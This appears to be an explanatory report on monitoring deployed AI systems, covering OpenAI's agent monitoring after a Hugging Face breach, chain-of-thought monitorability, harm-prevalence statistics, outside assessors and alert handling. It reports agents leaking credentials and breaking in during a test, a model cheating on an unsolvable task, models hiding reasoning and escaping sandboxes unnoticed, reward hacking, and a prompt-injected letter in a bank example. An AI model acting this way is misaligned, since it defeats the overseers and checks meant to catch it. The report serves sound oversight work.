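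Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The alert came from a tool that monitored the network. The monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions had concentrated on internal coding and largely did not cover research tests. A figure of 99.9% for coding traffic therefore does not apply to a test environment, where the safeguards are off and the models may be at their most dangerous.

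OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. Alerts also help only if staff stop the test. Staff had already received two alerts, but the tests continued after the first and resumed after the second. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

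OpenAI also tested its single-action review on recorded sessions from the breach. In this mode, which is available to customers in its coding product Codex, a second model checks any tool call that needs extra permissions before the call runs. In preliminary experiments, this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

The incident also revealed a warning sign that is easy to detect, which is a long session without progress. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to take part when they could use more reasoning. In a similar case at the AI Security Institute, a set-up mistake made a test unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to cheat. Operators can therefore monitor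 long, stalled sessions more closely, and should check whether the task is possible.

Even a good trajectory monitor might have missed part of the attack, because it was spread across several trajectories. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and other agents could retrieve them later. To see the whole attack, the operator has to link agents that use the same server, file or key, much as an investigator links accounts that share a payment card.

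### OpenAI's layered system

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines the layered system that OpenAI had by the end of October. Probes make the first selection, a model judge reviews the cases they pass on, and agents investigate those that remain suspicious. People decide how to respond. The system also passes on a random 5% of the cases that were not flagged.

The random share can help OpenAI find what an early layer misses. If the probes miss 100 bad trajectories, about five should turn up in the sample, and staff can look for what they have in common. If the probes miss only ten, the sample has a 60% chance of containing none. The sample also helps only if the next layer detects the bad cases in it. OpenAI therefore also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

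Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal AI agent monitoring as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affect its production safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR has not verified the fixes.

METR also estimated coverage at roughly 75 to 94% of internal agent traffic. The 99.9% figure from March referred only to coding, so METR's estimate is more useful for judging OpenAI's agents as a whole. If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it reads, and misbehaviour is equally common in the rest, it catches about 68% of all misbehaviour at 75% coverage and about 85% at 94% coverage. OpenAI was expanding the system at the time, so today's coverage may be higher.

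### The decline of visible reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Monitors can read it to learn what an agent is planning, sometimes before it acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring chains of thought but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Developers have no guarantee that a model will write down everything that influences its actions.

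Evidence suggests that models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker signal for monitoring. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published tests of how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Both times are estimates, and solving a maths problem differs from planning a break-in. Still, a model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also plan some harmful actions without leaving a written trace.

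The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following an explicit instruction, so the test doesn't show how often they omit content in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that some of the decline has been faster than they expected.

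An invented example shows the cost. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad trajectories when the plan appears in the reasoning and 55% when it has only the actions to go on. If the plan is visible in nine cases out of ten, overall recall is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 55% = 86.5%

If the plan is visible in only four cases out of ten, the monitor misses 31% of the cases instead of 13.5%. The operator would not see the missed cases, only a fifth fewer alerts, and the team might think that the agents were behaving better.

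The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their basic training improves and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. Developers can't simply avoid most of these changes, because they also use them to make models more capable.

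OpenAI has acknowledged the problem in its own product. In a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, it says that similar declines in future generations would soon leave it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour with its current systems. It is studying whether it can reverse part of the change.

Monitors that read only actions, the obvious substitute, also have limits. The institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while such a monitor was watching. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

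Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor worse, as when Anthropic's monitor accepted a model's explanation that the internet was a simulation. An operator who can afford it should therefore run one monitor that sees only the actions and another that also sees the reasoning, and investigate when they disagree. Probes offer a third source of evidence. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended) and describes probes that detect it in real time.

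The bank depends on its vendor for probes, and may not receive the full reasoning either. It can, however, remove the reasoning from a set of known bad trajectories, run its monitor on them again and record how far recall falls. It could repeat this test with trajectories from each new model to track how much its monitor still depends on the reasoning, a signal that the vendor's next release may weaken.

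## Measuring how often errors and harms occur

The number of alerts can change even when the amount of harm stays the same. It can fall because the monitor misses more cases, or rise because staff have lowered its alert threshold. To estimate how often a harm occurs, an operator has to correct the alert count for the monitor's errors or have people read a random sample of conversations that includes unflagged ones.

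### Correcting the share of flagged conversations

A filter flags harmful conversations at a rate equal to its recall and harmless ones at its false-positive rate. If *p* is the prevalence, then

flagged share = recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a filter flags 1.2% of the bank's 60,000 monthly conversations, or 720. The bank has not measured this filter's errors, so it uses the figures for Claude's self-assessment instead, a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The formula gives 0.2/77, or 0.26%, which is about 156 harmful conversations.

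A small error in the false-positive rate changes this result a great deal because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The prevalence is 0.39% if the true rate is 0.9%, but only 0.13% if it is 1.1%. To know the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, staff would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations, more than half a month's traffic. An error in the recall has less effect. If the recall were 60% instead of 78%, the estimate would rise only to 0.34%.

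The correction works much better for common events. If the filter flagged 20% of conversations, the same uncertainty about the false-positive rate would leave the estimate between 24.6% and 24.8%. The formula is also better at showing changes in prevalence than its level. If the flagged share rises from 1.2% to 1.3% while the filter's error rates stay the same, prevalence has risen by about 0.13 points, whatever the exact false-positive rate. But new customers or topics can change those error rates. If the flagged share falls below the assumed false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence, a sign that the borrowed rates do not fit the traffic.

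### Reading what the filter did not flag

The bank can measure its own filter instead. Staff read all 720 flagged conversations and find 40 harmful ones. They also read a random 5% (2,964) of the 59,280 unflagged conversations and find two more. Since they read one in 20 of these, the filter probably missed about 40. That makes about 80 harmful conversations, a prevalence of 0.13% and a recall of about 50%. The borrowed error rates had doubled the apparent prevalence and made the filter look much better than it was.

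However, an estimate based on only two harms is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, and multiplying by 20 gives between 5 and 145 missed harms. The total could therefore be from about 45 to 185, and the recall from 22% to 89%. If staff read 20% of the unflagged conversations and found eight harms, the total would lie between about 57 and 119 and the recall between 34% and 70%. They would have to read nearly 12,000 conversations, which would take about 400 hours at two minutes each.

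Staff can estimate missed harms more precisely with the same amount of reading if they read more of the conversations that nearly triggered the filter. Suppose 3,000 unflagged conversations have middling scores, and 36 of the 40 missed harms are among them. Staff read half of these and 2.5% of the rest, about 2,900 conversations in total. They count each harm found in the first group as two and each harm found in the second as 40. This weighted sampling cuts the typical error of the estimate (one standard deviation) from about 28 harms to about 14. It helps only if the filter tends to give harmful conversations higher scores, and a single harm found among the low-scoring conversations would still add 40 to the estimate.

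Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they will add about three false positives to a sample of 2,964, more than the two conversations that are actually harmful. A second person should therefore check every unflagged conversation that a reviewer labels harmful, because each one counts as 20 in the estimate.

### When a sample contains no harm

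Suppose staff read 3,000 random conversations and find nothing wrong. If the prevalence were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below about 0.1%. When *n* random cases contain no harm, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bank could still have up to 60 harmful conversations a month.

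A team can use the same arithmetic to work out how many conversations it needs to read to find a rare harm. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the team has to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The bank would need five months to collect that many, and one person would need about six years to read them at two minutes each.

The rule holds only if staff choose the conversations at random and recognise every instance of the harm. If they recognise only 80% of instances, the limit for 3,000 conversations rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. A company that reports finding no harm should therefore state how many conversations it reviewed and how it chose them.

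### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI faced these problems on a much larger scale when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the rates below. Some users fall into more than one row.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
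| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, while mania brings grandiose ideas, more energy and less need for sleep, according to definitions quoted by the Australian Psychological Society. The society puts the psychosis and mania row at 560,000 people a week and the suicide row at 1.2 million. These figures correspond to 800 million weekly users.

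The two columns count different things. Suppose every user sends 20 messages, and one user in 1,000 writes about suicide in ten of them while nobody else does. The rate is then 0.1% of users but 0.05% of messages. The definitions in the suicide row also differ. Comparing two companies' rates therefore requires checking the unit and the definition first.

OpenAI's announcement gives no recall, false-positive rate or margin of error, and it isn't clear whether the company corrected the rates for its classifier's mistakes. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that useful recall requires some false positives, and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

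The correction could be large, so a single percentage means little without the classifier's error rates. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the 0.07% were simply the share of users that a classifier flagged, and that it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Over 50 messages a week, it would wrongly flag about 0.05% of healthy users. If it also caught 80% of real cases, the true rate would be about 0.025%, or 200,000 people. If instead it made no false alarms but caught only half the real cases, the true rate would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million people.

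The announcement also reports that clinicians rated more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's answers and agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If half the answers were desirable, clinicians would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 71 to 77% is about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The clinicians were rating ChatGPT's answers, so their agreement doesn't show how well anyone can recognise psychosis from a user's messages.

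In difficult conversations about suicide, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. On an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models had handled badly and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad answer each week. In its announcement, OpenAI estimates that bad answers in live traffic fell by 65%, but it doesn't say how common they were, so an outsider can't work out how many people received one.

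Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 varied with the type of test. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. It responded appropriately 91% of the time when continuing real conversations that older models had sometimes handled poorly. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that its public chatbot uses, so the results don't measure how often the live product responds appropriately.

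OpenAI called conversations that raise such safety concerns "extremely rare". Critics replied that the rates still amount to hundreds of thousands of people, as Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) reports. Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, said that 0.07% is significant across a population, according to Arise TV. Both sides are right about the arithmetic, but cases are hard to detect when the rate is low, and the amount of help needed depends on the number of people. The rates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because people who were already ill also use it.

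In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. In April, STAT's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) still relied on the October figures but said they might be imprecise. OpenAI has warned that later measurements may not be comparable with the October figures because its definitions and tools will change. An operator can run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a few weeks to measure how much of any change comes from the new classifier.

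A count of users in distress doesn't show whether safeguards reach them. ChatGPT's parental controls are meant to notify parents when a teenager may be at risk. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that found failures in these alerts, and adds that OpenAI has released its first report on teenagers' use. To measure such failures, a tester has to follow a case from the teenager's message to the parent's phone.

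### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that nobody intervened although OpenAI's own system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the allegation about the flags is true, detection was not the main problem. The case also shows that the number of alerts can be much larger than the number of users flagged, since a weekly user rate would count him only once a week, however many of his messages the system flagged.

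By February 2026 a California court had combined mental-health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

In a more recent case, the parents of a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026 after her death, according to the Chinese news article *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* (吕, 2026). She had epilepsy and worried that her medication would affect her job search. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave her dangerous advice on reducing the dose, kept reassuring her when she described physical symptoms, and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and the level of the drug in her body was about a fifth of the minimum effective level. OpenAI called the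 case heartbreaking and said that she had used an older model and that newer ones are better at recognising emergencies.

No court has yet established what caused this death. But the alleged failure would fall outside all three of OpenAI's published categories, because a person who asks about a medicine may show no signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or attachment. A misuse filter would not flag the question either, because it was asked honestly. To measure how often a system gives dangerous medical advice, an operator would need to define such advice separately and have doctors read a random sample of conversations about medicines.

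Lawsuits can't show how often harm occurs, because most people who are harmed never sue and some who do may be wrong about the cause. But they can bring a company's logs into evidence. State investigators can also demand records. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating the safety of its users.

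### Questioning the live service from outside

Outsiders can measure some error rates without a company's permission by asking its live service questions they already know the answers to. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that includes faults such as missing or misleading sources as well as false statements. Poor sourcing affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. The answers date from 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models.

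Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' practical questions about voting to seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated. The share that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, was 5.9%. The second figure is closer to a rate of harm, but it does not measure how many voters were misled.

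About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each chatbot had answered 100 questions, the 95% intervals would be about 25 to 43% for Claude, 18 to 34% for Copilot and 6 to 17% for ChatGPT. Those intervals would show that Claude did worse than ChatGPT, but not whether it did worse than Copilot.

The average of 13.9% also doesn't measure how often voters got a wrong answer, because people use some chatbots far more than others. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions in the test, and 90% of voters who consulted a chatbot used ChatGPT, with the rest spread evenly over the other six, the average voter's error rate would be about 10.5%. A test meant to describe the public's experience should weight each product's results by how much people use it.

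Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

The objection is reasonable in principle, since results can differ between a website and an API, as they did for flattery. OpenAI recommends that test reports specify what claim the set-up was designed to support. But if Claude does about as badly on its website as through the API, missing safeguards can't explain much of its error rate. Separate figures for the website and the API, with the number of questions asked on each, would resolve this. Without them, the one-in-three figure is better evidence that a problem exists than of exactly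 how large it is.

Factual questions suit this kind of test because there is an official answer to check against. Conversations with people in distress are harder to test because nobody can ethically create real crises. The nonprofit research lab Transluce therefore simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes have trouble with stories and role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by providing anonymised information about how real users seek support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how the apps differ from the API versions that most evaluators test.

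Such tests can measure how often a model responds badly in a given situation, but not how often the situation arises. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) explains that researchers can study social media partly from outside by collecting what the platforms show people, but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Outsiders can ask users to donate their conversations, but this takes a long time and the donors may differ from other users. For example, someone in crisis is probably less likely to take part.

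Belli, who co-founded a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, also warns against relying on companies to grant access voluntarily. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, and Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act has since given researchers a legal route to data from social media platforms.

### Assessors inside the companies

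In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its main reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Assessors can examine the evidence in private and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic has given six people from the nonprofit METR what it calls employee-like access, with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

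METR's first report under this arrangement, published on 5 November, assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks on site, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep other AI developers from benefiting. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

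OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI must formally confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
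| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, but pays no fee. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says that its access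 is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo, for example, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

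The restriction on interviews matters because employees can point out problems that an assessor would not think to look for. The rule on confirming their statements is easier to defend because an employee may be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI keep an inconvenient statement out of a report. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

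OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they will not check its estimates of how many users are in distress. An assessor with access to ChatGPT's logs could check them by drawing a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages, having clinicians label them under strict privacy rules, and publishing the classifier's recall and the margin of error along with the rate. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 190,000 randomly chosen messages. The clinicians could read far fewer if the assessor also had the classifier's scores and sampled high-scoring messages more heavily.

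## Deciding what to do when a monitor raises an alert

When a monitor raises an alert, someone has to decide whether it is real, how serious it is and whether to stop part of the system, often within minutes and before anyone knows the cause. The operator can make many of these choices in advance.

### From an alert to a new test

Suppose that on a Saturday morning the bank's monitor reports an odd phone-number change. The chatbot read a letter that a customer had uploaded and then changed the customer's number, although the customer had asked only about a fee. The employee on call follows seven steps:

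1. Confirm the alert. The log shows that the customer never asked for the change. Finding the cause can wait.
2. Grade the severity. A stranger may be about to take over the account, so the employee chooses the highest level.
3. Contain the harm. The employee switches off all changes to contact details, restores the old number and locks the account.
4. Preserve the evidence. The bank copies the letter, the conversation, the standing instructions and the filter scores to a separate store, where the 30-day deletion rule does not apply.
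5. Tell those affected. A search for the same new number turns up two more customers. Staff call all three on their old numbers, because the new one probably belongs to the fraudster. They also check whether the law sets a deadline for telling an authority.
6. Repair the fault. From now on, the software demands a code sent to the old number before it changes anything.
7. Turn the case into a test. The team adds the letter and 20 reworded versions to the fixed test set. It checks that the chatbot ignores the hidden instruction, and that the monitor still raises an alert if the chatbot obeys.

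Containing harm can destroy evidence, for example when someone restarts a server or restores an old version. The bank's off switch therefore saves a copy of the current set-up first, if this takes only seconds.

Near misses deserve the same treatment. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Any employee can propose an incident for publication.

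### Severity levels

The invented bank uses four levels.

| Level | Example | A person looks within | Staff contain it within | Who may stop what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger to life, or theft in progress | A suicidal customer gets an answer about overdraft fees | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Anyone on call may shut down the whole chatbot |
| 2. Serious harm that is hard to undo, or loss of monitoring | An answer reveals another customer's data | 15 minutes | 1 hour | The failure's owner may switch off the function; the duty manager may shut down the chatbot |
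| 3. Harm that the bank can put right | The chatbot quotes a wrong fee | 4 working hours | 1 working day | The owner may restrict the function or order a rollback |
| 4. Nuisance | Answers become long-winded | 1 week | The next release | The release manager |

Staff also need a rule for alerts that are still unclear when time runs out. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the work. The bank follows a similar rule at levels 1 and 2, where an unresolved alert leads to a stop even if nobody has proved there is a danger.

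Severity scales designed for catastrophes are too coarse for deciding how to respond to alerts. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk by events that could kill more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. That threshold may help a company decide whether to release a model, but nearly every alert about an individual user would fall below it.

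### Measuring the response

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of a failure to the first alert | It covers only failures that somebody eventually found |
| Time to contain | From the first alert until the harm stops | An average hides the worst cases |
| Backlog | Alerts that nobody has reviewed, and the age of the oldest | It shrinks if staff close alerts without reading them properly |
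| Share of alerts reviewed | Alerts that a person has read, divided by all alerts | It rises if the operator raises the alert threshold |

The bank's 720 flags a month take only 24 hours to read at two minutes each. But if its reviewers work 40 of the 168 hours in a week, about three quarters of the flags will arrive while nobody is there, and one raised at five on Friday afternoon will wait 64 hours. If the bank contains 99 cases in ten minutes each and one in 64 hours, the median delay is ten minutes and the average is 48, and neither figure would alarm a manager. The bank should therefore report the longest delay as well, and have someone on call at weekends for the top two levels.

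### Reviewing 100,000 flags a day

A large service has too many flags for people to review, even if they work around the clock. If monitors flag 100,000 conversations a day and each takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes about 3,300 hours. At six hours of reading per shift, 556 reviewers would need to be on duty every day. To cover weekends, the company would need to employ about 780, and more to allow for holidays and illness.

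With 50 people on duty, the team could review 9,000 of the day's 100,000 flags, and the backlog would grow by 91,000 a day. Suppose 100 of the day's flags are urgent. If the team read flags in random order, it would find nine of the urgent ones on average. If a model ranked the flags and put 80 of the urgent ones in the top 9,000, the team would find those 80 by reading from the top. The other 20 would stay unread, so the team should spend some of its time on a random sample of low-ranked flags to learn what the ranking misses.

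Having just enough reviewers for the average day leads to long delays too, because flags arrive irregularly. For a single reviewer, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. At two minutes per flag, the wait is eight minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 38 minutes at 95% and more than three hours at 99%. The formula assumes that flags arrive at random and that review times vary widely. Waits are shorter in a large team, but they also climb steeply near full capacity.

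OpenAI seems to have too few people reviewing disturbing conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post on users in crisis that a "small team" reviews conversations in which people plan to harm others.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles alerts. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Banned users can appeal. The post gives no figures for staff, backlog or waiting times, so readers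 can't judge whether help comes too late.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a young person from Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the conversations described violent scenarios. About a dozen employees reviewed them. Some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a plaintiffs' law firm with an interest in the matter. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed its staff considered a referral. The company banned the account but took no further action.

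On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

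OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before the company referred a user to the police. The company found no credible and imminent plan in the conversations. It was right about imminence in a narrow sense, since the attack was nearly eight months away. But the rule has a weakness, because it excludes someone who intends to kill but has not chosen a date, which is when the police have the most time to act.

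The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT either, because she opened a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the police had named her, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. A further allegation, made in November, is that in the months before the attack ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If those conversations took place after the ban, OpenAI's monitors failed on the second account and its model failed to refuse, regardless of whether the decision about the police was right.

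None of the four response measures shows whether a decision was right. All four could have looked good in June 2025, because OpenAI found the account, staff read the conversations and the ban took effect. An operator can check its decisions by having a second team review a random sample of closed serious cases without knowing what the first team decided.

*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI said in late February it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. The April post still refers to an "imminent and credible" risk, so the wording of the rule has hardly changed, but a user no longer has to state the target, means and timing of an attack to meet it. Mental-health experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also says it bans a user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. How much the looser standard changes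 in practice depends on the reviewers, who now have more discretion.

Canadian ministers called a February meeting with OpenAI "disappointing". In September the government of British Columbia sued the company in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but it depends on what the police could lawfully have done with the conversations. The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Judging the reviewers' decision requires knowing what information they had when they made it.

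### When to tell the police

Warning signs look obvious after an attack, so judging a referral rule fairly also requires knowing how many other people wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those users will later attack someone. If the company reports all 10,000 accounts, 9,990 of the reports will be about people who would never have attacked anyone. If reviewers can narrow the reports down to 500 accounts that include seven of the ten attackers, 493 will still be about people who would never have done so.

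This can still be worth doing. The threshold formula for live filters applies here too, with *F* as the cost of a wrongful report and *M* as the cost of an attack. It needs one addition, *e*, the chance that the police prevent an attack once they know. The company should report a user whose chance of attacking exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *e* × *M*)

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful report and the police can prevent half of the attacks they hear about, reporting a user is justified when the risk of an attack is above about 0.2%. The 500 selected users have an average risk of 1.4%, while the full 10,000 have an average risk of 0.1%. These figures support reporting far more people than a strict test of imminence would allow, but only after careful human review.

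*F* is the weak point because it is hard to estimate and easy to underrate. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. A visit to someone in a mental-health crisis can do much worse harm. Careful review also exposes private conversations to more strangers. Employees and contractors already read some conversations for other reasons. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT prompts, including sensitive personal ones, to improve OpenAI's models. Users can't reasonably be expected to know which readers might call the police.

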